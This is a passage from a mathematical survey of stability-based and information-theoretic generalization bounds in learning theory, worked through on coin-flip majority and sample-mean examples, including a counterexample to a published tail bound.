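The derivation needs independent, identically distributed examples and finite expected losses. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker likewise assume only that the expectations exist. The loss need not be bounded, convex or continuous, and the hypothesis class can be arbitrarily rich. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that the proof uses only the fact that training and fresh examples are interchangeable, with no concentration inequality.

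The identity can fail when the data contain duplicates. Suppose a training set of 100 examples consists of 50 distinct ones, each appearing twice, with continuous inputs and coin-flip labels. If we replace one copy, the nearest-neighbour rule still finds the other, so its loss on the removed example stays at zero. The average replace-one sensitivity is therefore zero, but the gap is $1/2$.

For a random rule, we also take the expectations over the rule's randomness. Each of the two terms in $s_i$ involves a single run, so its expectation is the same whether or not the runs share a seed. Sharing a seed matters only when we take absolute values.

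Any measure that is at least as large as the average replace-one sensitivity bounds the expected gap. Uniform stability is one such measure, but it equals 1 for the majority rule, so its bound is uninformative there. Because the expected gap equals the average replace-one sensitivity, one goes to zero at a given rate if and only if the other does, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. So if a sensitivity measure stays large while the expected gap goes to zero, it must be measuring something other than the average gap.

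### The majority rule

Suppose the majority rule is trained on 101 fair coin flips and one flip is replaced with a new random flip. The prediction changes only if the other 100 flips tie and the new flip differs from the old one, which happens with probability 0.0398. The loss on the old flip then rises from 0 to 1, so by the identity the expected gap is also 0.0398.

A direct computation of the gap confirms this. With $K$ heads, it is $|2K-101|/202$. The binomial coefficients satisfy

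$$(2k-101)\binom{101}{k}=101\left[\binom{100}{k-1}-\binom{100}{k}\right],$$

so in the sum over $k$ from 51 to 101 everything cancels except $101\binom{100}{50}$. Samples with a majority of tails contribute the same amount, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|2K-101|=101\binom{100}{50}\Big/2^{100}\approx8.04.$$

Dividing by 202 gives 0.0398 again.

The sensitivity argument is shorter, and it extends at once to a biased coin. If heads has probability $p$, two flips differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the expected gap is

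$$2p(1-p)\cdot\binom{100}{50}\,p^{50}(1-p)^{50}.$$

For $p=0.6$ this is about 0.005, an eighth of the value for a fair coin, because the other 100 flips rarely tie. Individual samples can now have a negative gap. With 55 heads, for instance, the rule predicts heads, so its training error is $46/101\approx0.455$ and its population risk is 0.4.

### The sample mean

Let the examples be numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The rule returns their average $m$, and the loss is the squared distance $(h-z)^2$. Replacing $Z_i$ moves the average by $d=(Z_i'-Z_i)/n$, so the loss on $Z_i$ changes by

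$$(m+d-Z_i)^2-(m-Z_i)^2=2d(m-Z_i)+d^2.$$

The expected value of $d^2$ is $2\sigma^2/n^2$. In the other term, $Z_i'$ is independent of both $m$ and $Z_i$, and the covariance of $Z_i$ with $m$ is $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected value is

$$\frac2n\Big(\sigma^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}.$$

The sum is exactly $2\sigma^2/n$. Most of it comes from $2d(m-Z_i)$, because each example pulls the average towards itself and removing the example removes that pull.

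The textbook calculation gives the same gap, $2\sigma^2/n$. The expected population risk is $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n$, since the expected squared distance between the sample mean and $\mu$ is $\sigma^2/n$. The expected training error is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2/n$, since the sample mean is the point that fits the sample best.

For 101 fair flips coded as 0 and 1, $\sigma^2=1/4$ and the average's gap is $1/202\approx0.005$, about an eighth of the majority rule's. The average's gap also shrinks faster as $n$ grows, like $1/n$ compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for the majority rule.

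The identity also holds for normally distributed data, even though the squared loss is then unbounded and uniform stability is infinite. But the data must have finite variance, because otherwise every hypothesis has infinite population risk and there is no expected gap to compute.

### The leave-one-out version

Deleting $Z_i$ instead of replacing it gives a similar formula. The hypothesis $A(S^{\setminus i})$ has never met $Z_i$, so its expected loss on $Z_i$ is the expected risk of a rule trained on $n-1$ examples. If $\bar R_k$ denotes the expected population risk after training on $k$ examples, then

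$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big]=\bar R_{n-1}-\mathbb{E}\,R_S(A(S)).$$

Deleting an example, unlike replacing one, shortens the sample, so the right-hand side compares the test error of a rule trained on $n-1$ examples with the training error of a rule trained on $n$. *Average Stability is Invariant to Data Preconditioning* (2016) writes this side as the expected gap at $n-1$ examples, which is not quite exact. For the average of 101 coin flips, the leave-one-out quantity is 0.004975, while the expected gap is 0.005 at 100 examples and 0.004950 at 101.

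The gap at $n$ examples equals the leave-one-out quantity minus $\bar R_{n-1}-\bar R_n$, the improvement in test error from the last example. This correction is usually small for a sensible rule, but it can be large for a strange one, such as the odd-even rule, whose prediction depends only on the sample size. On 101 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, that rule has an expected gap of zero, but the leave-one-out quantity is 0.8, because the risk at 100 examples is 0.9 and the expected training error at 101 is 0.1.

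The mismatch does not matter when bounding the excess risk of a rule that minimises training error. The expected training error of such a rule is at most the lowest population risk in the class, so the leave-one-out quantity is at least the expected excess risk of the rule trained on $n-1$ examples.

The leave-one-out estimate is the average of $\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z_i)$ over $i$, which we can compute from the data by retraining the rule $n$ times. Its expected value is $\bar R_{n-1}$. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules*, warn that it may vary more from sample to sample than the training error does, because the $n$ retrained hypotheses come from almost the same data and their errors can be strongly correlated.

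### When positive and negative gaps cancel

Average replace-one sensitivity can be negative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an extreme case in which a hypothesis is a finite set of points between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if the example lies in the set and 0 otherwise. Their rule returns the sample itself, or the empty set if two examples coincide. If the data distribution is continuous, the training error is 1, the population risk is 0 and the gap is $-1$. Replacing an example lowers the loss on that example from 1 to 0, so the sensitivity is also $-1$.

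A rule's gap can also be sometimes positive and sometimes negative. For the memorising rule mentioned earlier, the first training label decided whether the gap was $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. Alabdulmohsin (2016), in *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning*, constructs a rule for which a coin toss decides the sign. The inputs are drawn from a continuous distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. A fixed function $h^\star$ gives each input its correct label, and the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely. The loss is 1 when the hypothesis disagrees with $h^\star$ and 0 when it agrees.

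The rule tosses a fair coin to decide whether its hypothesis gives every training input the correct label or gives every one the wrong label. In both cases, the hypothesis labels all other inputs at random. A new input almost surely differs from all the training inputs, so the population risk is always $1/2$. The training error is 0 or 1, so the gap is $1/2$ in absolute value on every sample, but its average is zero.

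Replacing a training input raises the expected loss on that input from 0 to $1/2$ if the rule has memorised the correct labels, and lowers it from 1 to $1/2$ if the rule has memorised the wrong ones. The two changes cancel on average. Taking absolute values would not reveal them if one averages over the coin toss first, because the expected loss is then $1/2$ at every input and for every sample. Even uniform stability is therefore zero when it compares expected losses.

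If the rule also outputs one extra bit recording the coin's result, the loss can reverse all the predictions whenever the coin selected the wrong labels. The training error is then always 0 while the population risk is still $1/2$, so the expected gap is $1/2$. A zero expected gap under one loss therefore does not guarantee a small gap under another, and Alabdulmohsin requires a small expected gap under every bounded loss at once.

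Cancellation on this scale is impossible for rules that come close to minimising training error. Suppose the class contains a best hypothesis $h^\star$. A rule that minimises training error has a training error no higher than that of $h^\star$ and a population risk no lower, so

$$\mathrm{gap}(A(S),S)\ge R(h^\star)-R_S(h^\star).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary sampling error of one fixed hypothesis, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The gap can therefore never fall far below zero on a typical sample, and if its average is small, it cannot often be far above zero either. For losses between $-B$ and $B$ and a rule whose expected training error exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

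$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{gap}|\le|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}|+2\varepsilon+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}.$$

Alabdulmohsin's rule has the worst possible training error half the time, so its $\varepsilon$ is large and the bound permits the cancellation.

### Absolute changes and the size of the gap

For other rules, one can rule out cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss instead of the signed change. This controls the expected square of the gap, in which positive and negative gaps both count. Let the loss lie between 0 and $M$ and let the rule ignore the order of its examples. Write $a$ for the average absolute change, when one example is replaced, in the loss on the outgoing example, $b$ for the change on a fresh example and $c$ for the change on another training example that stays in the sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that

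$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{gap}^2\big]\le\frac{M^2}{2n}+M(a+b+c).$$

They also state a version with $3a$ in place of $a+b+c$, which needs only pointwise hypothesis stability.

The exchange of names explains where these terms come from. Write $G(S)$ for the gap. One factor of $G(S)^2$ is an average of differences between the loss on $Z_i'$ and the loss on $Z_i$, and exchanging the two names in the part with $Z_i'$ gives

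$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(S)^2\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[G(S^{(i)})\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-G(S)\,\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big].$$

Replacing an example now changes both the loss on $Z_i$, which accounts for $a$, and the gap that multiplies it. The gap changes because the population risk changes, which accounts for $b$, and because the losses on the remaining training examples change, which accounts for $c$. The new example also replaces the old one in the training average, which leaves a term of order $M^2/n$. Some such term is unavoidable, because the gap varies from sample to sample even for a rule that ignores its data.

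The square of the gap is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it. (In this form it is known as Chebyshev's inequality.) With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mathrm{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gap}^2]}{\delta}}.$$

This high-probability bound is often loose. When the majority rule changes its prediction, the loss on every flip changes by 1, so $a=b=c=0.0398$. The bound on the expected squared gap is 0.124, while the true value is $1/404$, or about 0.0025. At $\delta=0.05$ the resulting bound on the gap is 1.58, which is uninformative because the gap never exceeds $1/2$. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 for 95% of samples would take about 5.7 million flips with this method, but only 185 by counting the two hypotheses.

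The method does much better with the leave-one-out estimate of the nearest-neighbour rule. For leave-one-out estimates, Bousquet and Elisseeff need only hypothesis stability under deletion. If this is at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the population risk exceeds the leave-one-out estimate by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{M^2+6Mn\beta}{2n\delta}}.$$

The nearest-neighbour rule has $\beta\le1/n$ under the 0-1 loss, so with 10,000 examples the excess is at most 0.084 for 95% of samples. This bound holds even when the labels are coin flips, in which case the training error, which is always zero, is $1/2$ below the true error.

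The bound's main weakness is its dependence on $\delta$. The bound on the squared gap grows like $1/\delta$, so moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the bound on the gap seven times larger. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the same change makes the bound 1.5 times larger.

Average absolute changes alone cannot give a much better tail bound than Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose the inputs are continuous, the labels are coin flips, and a rule predicts heads for every input in 999 runs out of 1,000, regardless of its data. In the remaining runs, it memorises the training labels and predicts heads for every other input. If the two runs being compared share a seed, $a=0.0005$ and $b=c=0$. For a large sample, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the gap reaches $1/2$ at about 0.2%. The true probability is 0.1%, however large the sample becomes. The average change can be small even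 if the rule occasionally fails completely, so tails that shrink exponentially require either control over higher moments of the change, as in the work of Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, or a worst-case limit such as uniform stability.

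## Average change in the output distribution and the gap for every bounded loss

Average replace-one sensitivity gives the expected gap for one chosen loss, and its value for the same learning rule can be very different under another loss. *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2015) proposed a measure that does not depend on the loss and bounds the expected gap for every loss with values between 0 and 1. The measure is the average distance between the distribution of the hypothesis and its distribution given the value of one training example.

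### Variational information

Pick one example $\hat Z$ at random from the training sample. Let $P$ be the distribution of the hypothesis over random samples and any randomness in the rule. Let $P_z$ be its distribution when $\hat Z=z$ and the other $n-1$ examples are still random. The *variational information* between the hypothesis and the example is

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_Z,P).$$

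Alabdulmohsin's original measure of stability is $1-J$, and the later papers work with $J$ directly. Bayes' rule gives a second form. If $D_h$ is the distribution of $\hat Z$ among samples for which the rule returned $h$, then

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\mathrm{TV}(D_h,D).$$

Both expressions equal the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the hypothesis and the example and the product of their separate distributions. $J$ is 0 when the hypothesis is independent of the example, and it never exceeds 1.

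Unlike TV-stability, $J$ is informative about deterministic rules. It fixes one example and averages over the rest, so even a deterministic rule has a distribution of outputs. Suppose the rule returns the number of heads in 101 fair flips. If the fixed flip is a tail, the output is distributed like the number of heads in 100 flips. If it is a head, that distribution shifts up by 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.0796, the probability of exactly 50 heads in 100 flips.

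It makes little difference whether the comparison is between one value and the average, or between two values of the replaced example. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from $D$, then

$$J\le\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_Z,P_{Z'})\le 2J.$$

The first inequality holds because $P$ is the average of $P_{Z'}$ over $Z'$, and the distance to an average is at most the average distance. The second follows from the triangle inequality, with $P$ as the intermediate point. When examples take only two values, as coin flips do, the middle term equals $J$. Two fair flips differ half the time, so the count of heads has $J=0.0796/2=0.0398$.

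The same averaging argument shows that $J$ is at most the average total variation distance between the outputs on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$. TV-stable and differentially private rules therefore have a small $J$. The converse is false, because the count of heads has a small $J$ even though the average distance between its outputs on neighbouring samples is 1/2.

### Why J bounds the gap

The proof takes a few lines. The expected training error is the average of $\ell(h,z)$ when $h$ is the hypothesis and $z$ is a random example from its own sample. The expected population risk is the average of the same function when $z$ is a fresh example, independent of $h$. The first average uses the joint distribution and the second uses the product of the marginals. For a function between 0 and 1, two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, so

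$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}(A(S),S)\big|\le J.$$

The bound requires the loss to depend on the sample only through the hypothesis. Otherwise, the loss could be 0 on the training examples and 1 everywhere else. With continuous data, every rule would then have a gap of 1, including rules that ignore their data and have $J=0$.

*Towards a Unified Theory of Learning and Information* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) explains that the condition also determines what counts as part of the hypothesis. If a program rescales inputs using the mean and spread of the training data, the mean and spread are part of the hypothesis, because predictions on new inputs depend on them. So is a list of input features that the program selected from the data. The constant that a support vector machine uses to trade training errors against a simpler boundary is not part of the hypothesis, because the finished classifier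 never uses it.

No smaller bound works for all losses. For a fixed data distribution, define

$$\ell^\star(h,z)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D_h(z)\le D(z),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This loss penalises a hypothesis exactly on the values that are no more common in the samples leading to it than under $D$. For each $h$, the population risk minus the average training error is the sum of $D(z)-D_h(z)$ over the penalised values, which is $\mathrm{TV}(D_h,D)$. Averaging over $h$ gives an expected gap of exactly $J$. Nobody could compute $\ell^\star$ in practice because it uses the unknown distribution $D$, but it satisfies the condition since $D$ does not depend on the sample.

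Alabdulmohsin calls the resulting property *uniform generalisation*. A rule has it if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a sample size beyond which the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value for every data distribution and every permitted loss. The definition takes the worst case over distributions and losses but averages over samples and the rule's own randomness. By the equivalence theorem, a rule generalises uniformly if and only if $\sup_D J$ tends to zero as the sample grows. The 2015 proof uses a loss and a distribution whose gap is arbitrarily close to this supremum, since there may be no worst distribution.

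$J$ is a stricter test than average replace-one sensitivity. The rule that memorises either the right or the wrong labels, depending on a coin toss, has an expected gap of zero under one loss, but its $J$ is 1 because its hypothesis encodes the whole sample.

### The count of heads

The second form of $J$ gives the value for the count of heads again, without comparing binomial distributions. If a sample of 101 flips has $k$ heads, a flip picked at random from it is a head with probability $k/101$. The total variation distance from a fair flip is $|k/101-1/2|$, so

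$$J=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\frac{K}{101}-\frac12\Big|=\frac{8.04}{202}\approx0.0398.$$

For $n$ flips this is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. Abraham de Moivre found the formula for such average deviations in the 1730s. With an odd number of flips, a fair coin also gives the largest value, so 0.0398 is the supremum over all biases of the coin.

The worst loss for this hypothesis is the 0-1 loss of the majority rule. When heads are in the majority, tails are under-represented in the sample, so $\ell^\star$ is 1 for a tail and 0 for a head. The expected gap for this loss is indeed 0.0398.

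Other losses give gaps far below the bound. Under the squared loss, for example, the share of heads has an expected gap of $1/202$, an eighth of $J$. Someone who cares only about squared loss would therefore learn little from $J$.

Since the order of the flips says nothing about the value of a flip picked at random, no rule trained on 101 fair flips can have a larger $J$ than the count. The majority rule thus overfits as much as any rule can, on average, from this data with a loss between 0 and 1. Alabdulmohsin extends the calculation to examples with $k$ possible values, for which every rule satisfies, up to terms of smaller order,

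$$J\le\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{2\pi n}}.$$

A rule that returns its sample reaches this bound when all $k$ values are equally likely. With 1,000 possible values, it takes about 64,000 examples to guarantee $J\le0.05$ for every rule. With continuous data, no sample size guarantees this, because a rule that returns its sample has $J=1$.

For large or infinite domains, Alabdulmohsin gives a bound that depends on the rule. Each hypothesis $h$ picks out the set of values at least as common under $D_h$ as under $D$. If these sets have VC dimension $d$ and $n>d+1$, then $J$ is at most

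$$\frac{4+\sqrt{d\,(1+\ln 2n)}}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

For the fair-coin count, the sets are {heads} and {tails}, so $d=1$ and the bound at 101 flips is 0.46. This is more than eleven times the true value, though the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows.

### Processing the hypothesis or the data

Post-processing the hypothesis never raises $J$. This follows from the equivalence, because any loss on the processed hypothesis is also a loss on the original one, with the processing built in. Processing therefore cannot increase the worst gap.

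For a fair coin, rounding the share of heads to a majority vote leaves $J$ at 0.0398, although it ruined uniform stability. Alabdulmohsin uses this pair of rules as an example of processing that improves the bound, but the bound improves only if the coin is biased. If heads has probability 0.6, the share of heads has $J\approx0.039$ and the majority vote has $J\approx0.005$.

Random processing can lower $J$ even when the coin is fair. A rule that predicts heads with probability equal to the share of heads is equivalent to copying a randomly chosen training flip. Each flip has a 1/101 chance of being copied, so $J$ falls to $1/202$. Alabdulmohsin's practical examples include setting small weights in a linear model to zero and some methods of pruning decision trees.

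Reducing the gap may raise the training error. Always predicting heads instead of using the vote brings $J$ to zero, but on a coin that lands tails 90% of the time it also raises the error from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Adding independent noise to each example before training has a similar effect. The hypothesis depends on a true example only through its noisy version, so $J$ measured against the true examples is at most $J$ measured against the noisy ones. Suppose someone records each of the 101 fair flips wrongly with probability 0.1 and the majority rule uses the records. Measured against the true flips, its $J$ falls from 0.0398 to 0.0318 and its training error rises from 0.460 to 0.468. The population risk stays at 1/2, so the noise narrows the gap without improving the predictions.

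However, noise also changes the distribution of the data the rule receives. This can raise $J$ for a particular distribution, though not the supremum of $J$ over distributions, which is the quantity in Alabdulmohsin's 2015 result. On a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the majority rule has $J$ of about $10^{-24}$. If each record is wrong with probability 0.4, only 58% of the records are heads on average, the vote becomes much closer, and $J$ rises to about 0.0008.

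### From the average to individual samples

$J$ limits an average over samples, and gaps of opposite sign can cancel in an average. Alabdulmohsin argued in 2016 that a small $J$ nevertheless makes large gaps rare, and published the result as *An Information-Theoretic Route from Generalization in Expectation to Generalization in Probability* (2017). The 2016 bound is

$$\Pr\big[|\mathrm{gap}|\ge t\big]\le\frac1t\left(\frac52J+\sqrt{\frac{\ln3}{2n}}\right).$$

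For the majority rule on 101 fair flips, the bound at $t=0.2$ is about 0.87, while the true probability is below 1 in 10,000. The version in Alabdulmohsin's 2020 article has 7/2 in place of 5/2, which raises the bound to 1.07 and makes it uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1.

The proof attaches a label to the hypothesis. The label records whether the training error is at least $t$ above the population risk, at least $t$ below it, or neither. A loss that can read the label can reverse itself in one of the first two cases, so that large gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. The expected gap under the new loss is at least $t$ times the probability of a large gap. If $J_+$ is the variational information of the hypothesis and label together, this gives

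$$\Pr\big[|\mathrm{gap}|\ge t\big]\le\frac{J_+}{t}.$$

The argument is sound up to this point, but its remaining step is false for a fixed data distribution. That step claims that a label with three possible values can add only a little information, so that $J_+\le\frac52J+\sqrt{\ln3/(2n)}$. A later construction in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) is a counterexample.

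In the construction, the examples are long random strings of zeros and ones, and the sample size $n$ is a power of two. The hypothesis is a division of all possible strings into blocks of $n$. One block is the training sample, and the rule fills the others at random. (If the sample contains duplicates, the whole division is random.) The loss on a string is 1 if its block contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. All the training examples share a block, so the training error is either 0 or 1. About half of all blocks contain an odd number of ones, so the population risk is close to 1/2.

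One cannot tell from the division which block was the sample, so the hypothesis is independent of each training example on its own, and $J=0$. But the gap is at least 1/4 in absolute value with probability at least 1/2. The 2016 bound would limit that probability to at most 0.37 for $n=64$, and this limit would go to zero as $n$ grows.

A single extra bit, whether the training error was 0 or 1, rules out about half the blocks and raises the variational information from 0 to about 1/2. Alabdulmohsin's proof bounds the label's contribution when the hypothesis is independent of the whole sample, and then applies that bound to all rules. Here the hypothesis is independent of each example separately, but the examples are dependent given the hypothesis, because any one of them identifies the block that contains the rest.

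Alabdulmohsin also states the tail bound with the supremum of $J$ over all data distributions. The counterexample does not refute that version, because its rule has $J$ close to 1 for some other distributions. (If the data come from a small portion of the strings, the sample's block is likely to be the only one that lies entirely inside that portion.) But the published proof derives the supremum version from the false one, so the supremum version would need a new proof.

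Several narrower guarantees survive:

- If the hypothesis already determines its own training error, the label adds nothing and the probability of a gap of at least $t$ is at most $J/t$. The count of heads is such a hypothesis. Under any loss between 0 and 1, at most 20% of samples of 101 fair flips have a gap of 0.2 or more.
- If the training error never exceeds the population risk, Markov's inequality also gives $J/t$. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that training error above population risk, which their example needs, is rare in practice.
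- For a rule that minimises training error, the probability that the *excess risk* is at least $t$ is at most $J/t$, as Alabdulmohsin shows. Excess risk is never negative, and for such a rule its average is at most the expected gap.

For learning rules in general, Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the expected squared gap in terms of how much the hypothesis reveals about pairs of examples. Pairs are enough to detect the block construction, because two training examples always fall in the same block and two fresh ones almost never do.

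Ligett and Shenfeld (2019), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, take another route, for an analyst who puts a series of questions to the same sample and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. They start from the same distance, $\mathrm{TV}(D_h,D)$, but apply it to each possible output $h$ instead of averaging over all outputs at once. Their condition requires that, for every set $E$ of outputs,

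$$\Pr[E]\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(D_h,D)\,\big|\,h\in E\big]-\varepsilon\Big)\le\delta.$$

When $\delta\le\varepsilon$, an output with a distance above $2\varepsilon$ then has probability of at most $\delta/\varepsilon$. The condition survives post-processing, as $J$ does.

Ligett and Shenfeld assume that the questions ask for averages of bounded functions and that the answers are accurate on the sample. They prove that their condition is then sufficient for the answers to stay close to the population values, and necessary if it allows for one more question. In the block construction, every output has a distance of zero, so the division alone satisfies the condition. If an analyst then asked for the training error, the answer would be accurate, but the division and the answer together would violate the condition.

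Alabdulmohsin uses a simple rule to prove that no correct tail bound based on $J$ alone can shrink faster than $J/t$. With probability $\delta$ the rule returns a fraction $t$ of its training examples, picked at random, and otherwise it returns the empty set. The loss is 0 on the returned examples and 1 elsewhere, so the population risk is always 1 because the data are continuous. The training error is $1-t$ when the rule returns examples and 1 otherwise. The gap therefore equals $t$ with probability $\delta$, which is exactly $J/t$ because $J=t\delta$. With $t=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $J$ is only 0.01, but the gap is 0.2 in one run in twenty, whatever the sample size.

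## Average-case bounds from mutual information

Variational information misses any dependence that shows up only across several examples, as in the block construction, and it does not add up neatly over a sample. KL divergence does. The *mutual information* between two variables is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathrm{KL}(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_X\times P_Y).$$

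With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. If $W$ is the hypothesis that a rule returns on the sample $S$, the chain rule gives

$$I(S;W)=\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the information the hypothesis gives about $Z_i$, given the earlier examples. For a deterministic rule, $I(S;W)$ is the entropy of the output. The majority rule on fair flips returns each side half the time, so its mutual information is $\ln2\approx0.693$ nats.

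### The bound for the whole sample

For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}(W,S)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

Russo and Zou proved a bound of this kind in 2016 for finite hypothesis classes, and Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to infinite ones. The proof rests on an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $f$ and any number $\lambda$,

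$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\ge\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P f-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q e^{\lambda f}.$$

Let $P$ be the joint distribution of sample and hypothesis, $Q$ the product of their marginals, and $f$ the gap. Under $P$, the average of $f$ is the expected gap $g$. Under $Q$, the hypothesis is independent of the sample, so its training error is an average of $n$ independent losses, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the last term by $\lambda^2/(8n)$. Hence $I(S;W)\ge\lambda g-\lambda^2/(8n)$. The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda=4ng$, where it equals $2ng^2$, and solving for $g$ gives the bound. The hypothesis that the rule actually returns depends on the sample, and $I(S;W)$ accounts for this dependence in the bound.

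The majority rule's mutual information of 0.693 nats gives a bound of 0.059 for 101 flips, about one and a half times the true gap of 0.0398. Some papers state looser constants. For example, *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) replaces one example at a time and obtains $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a rule that reveals $d$ bits, which is 0.0995 here. Xu and Raginsky also allow unbounded losses if the loss of each fixed hypothesis is *$\sigma$-sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound is then $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(S;W)/n}$, and a loss between 0 and 1 has $\sigma=1/2$.

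Mutual information also survives the step that broke the tail bound for $J$. A label that records the sign of the gap can add at most $\ln2$ to $I(S;W)$, whatever the rule, so the same argument now yields

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)+\ln2}{2n}}.$$

For tail probabilities, Xu and Raginsky imagine running the rule on many independent samples and picking out the run with the largest gap. They find that the gap exceeds $t$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples if

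$$n\ge\frac{2}{t^2}\left(\frac{I(S;W)}{\delta}+\ln\frac2\delta\right).$$

Keeping the majority rule's gap below 0.1 for 95% of samples takes about 3,510 flips by this formula, compared with 5.7 million by Chebyshev's inequality and 185 by counting hypotheses. *Information, Concentration, and Learning* (Raginsky, 2019) notes that the term $I(S;W)/\delta$ keeps the result from being a true high-probability bound.

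### One example at a time

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, apply the same argument to each example separately and average the results:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{I(W;Z_i)}{2}}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1 this also follows from the bound by $J$ and Pinsker's inequality, so $J$ is at least as tight.

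The one-example bound is never worse than the whole-sample bound. Since the examples are independent,

$$I(W;Z_i\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1})=I(W,Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1};Z_i)\ge I(W;Z_i).$$

The mutual information terms for the individual examples sum to at most $I(S;W)$, and the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average.

The majority rule's prediction matches a given training flip with probability 0.5398, so it carries only 0.00317 nats of information about that flip. The resulting bound is 0.03982, and the true gap is 0.03979. Summed over all 101 flips, the information is 0.320 nats, less than half of the 0.693 nats the prediction carries about the flips jointly. The rest comes from the dependence between flips once the prediction is known. This dependence has no effect on the expected gap, but it can affect the gap on individual samples, as in the block construction.

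A more detailed hypothesis gives larger bounds. The number of heads in 101 fair flips carries about 3.03 nats of information about the sample, which gives a whole-sample bound of 0.122. The one-example bound is 0.050, which is above $J=0.0398$ because Pinsker's inequality is not exact here.

### Erasure information and leave-one-out stability

Neither bound asks directly what happens when one example changes and the others stay put. *Erasure information* does:

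$$I^-(S;W)=\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid\text{all the other examples}).$$

Raginsky and co-authors used $I^-(S;W)$ as a measure of stability in *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms* (2016). Each term is the average KL divergence from the rule's output distribution on $S$ to the mixture of its output distributions when $Z_i$ is drawn afresh. Each term therefore measures sensitivity to replacing one example, with KL divergence as the distance. As in the earlier comparison of $I(W;Z_i)$ with the chain-rule terms, conditioning on more independent examples cannot lower any term, so $I(S;W)\le I^-(S;W)$. They add that KL-stability bounds every term. In the parametrisation used earlier, an $\varepsilon$-KL-stable rule has $I^-(S;W)\le2\varepsilon^2n$ and hence an expected gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

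Flipping one label changes the majority rule's prediction only if the other 100 labels tie, and in that case the prediction reveals the label completely. Each term is therefore $0.0796\ln2\approx0.055$ nats. The total is 5.57 nats, eight times the mutual information, and gives a bound of 0.166. This bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$.

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, delete an example instead of replacing it. Their *average leave-one-out KL stability* requires, for every sample $S$,

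$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}\big(A(S)\,\|\,A(S^{\setminus i})\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

This is Dong and Yoshida's average sensitivity with KL divergence in place of total variation. It implies $I(S;W)\le n\varepsilon$, and therefore an expected gap of at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The proof uses erasure information. The mixture of the output distributions over redraws of $Z_i$ is the distribution with the smallest average KL divergence from them, so replacing it with $A(S^{\setminus i})$ cannot reduce that average.

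If a fair coin breaks ties, each of the 51 deletions that create a tie in the majority rule's worst sample contributes $\ln2$, so $\varepsilon=0.350$. This $\varepsilon$ is finite, unlike KL-stability under replacement, but it hardly changes with more flips, so the bound stays near 0.42.

| Measure for the majority rule on 101 flips | Nats per flip | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| One-example information | 0.0032 | 0.0398 |
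| Mutual information with the whole sample | 0.0069 | 0.059 |
| Erasure information | 0.055 | 0.166 |
| Leave-one-out KL stability | 0.350 | 0.418 |

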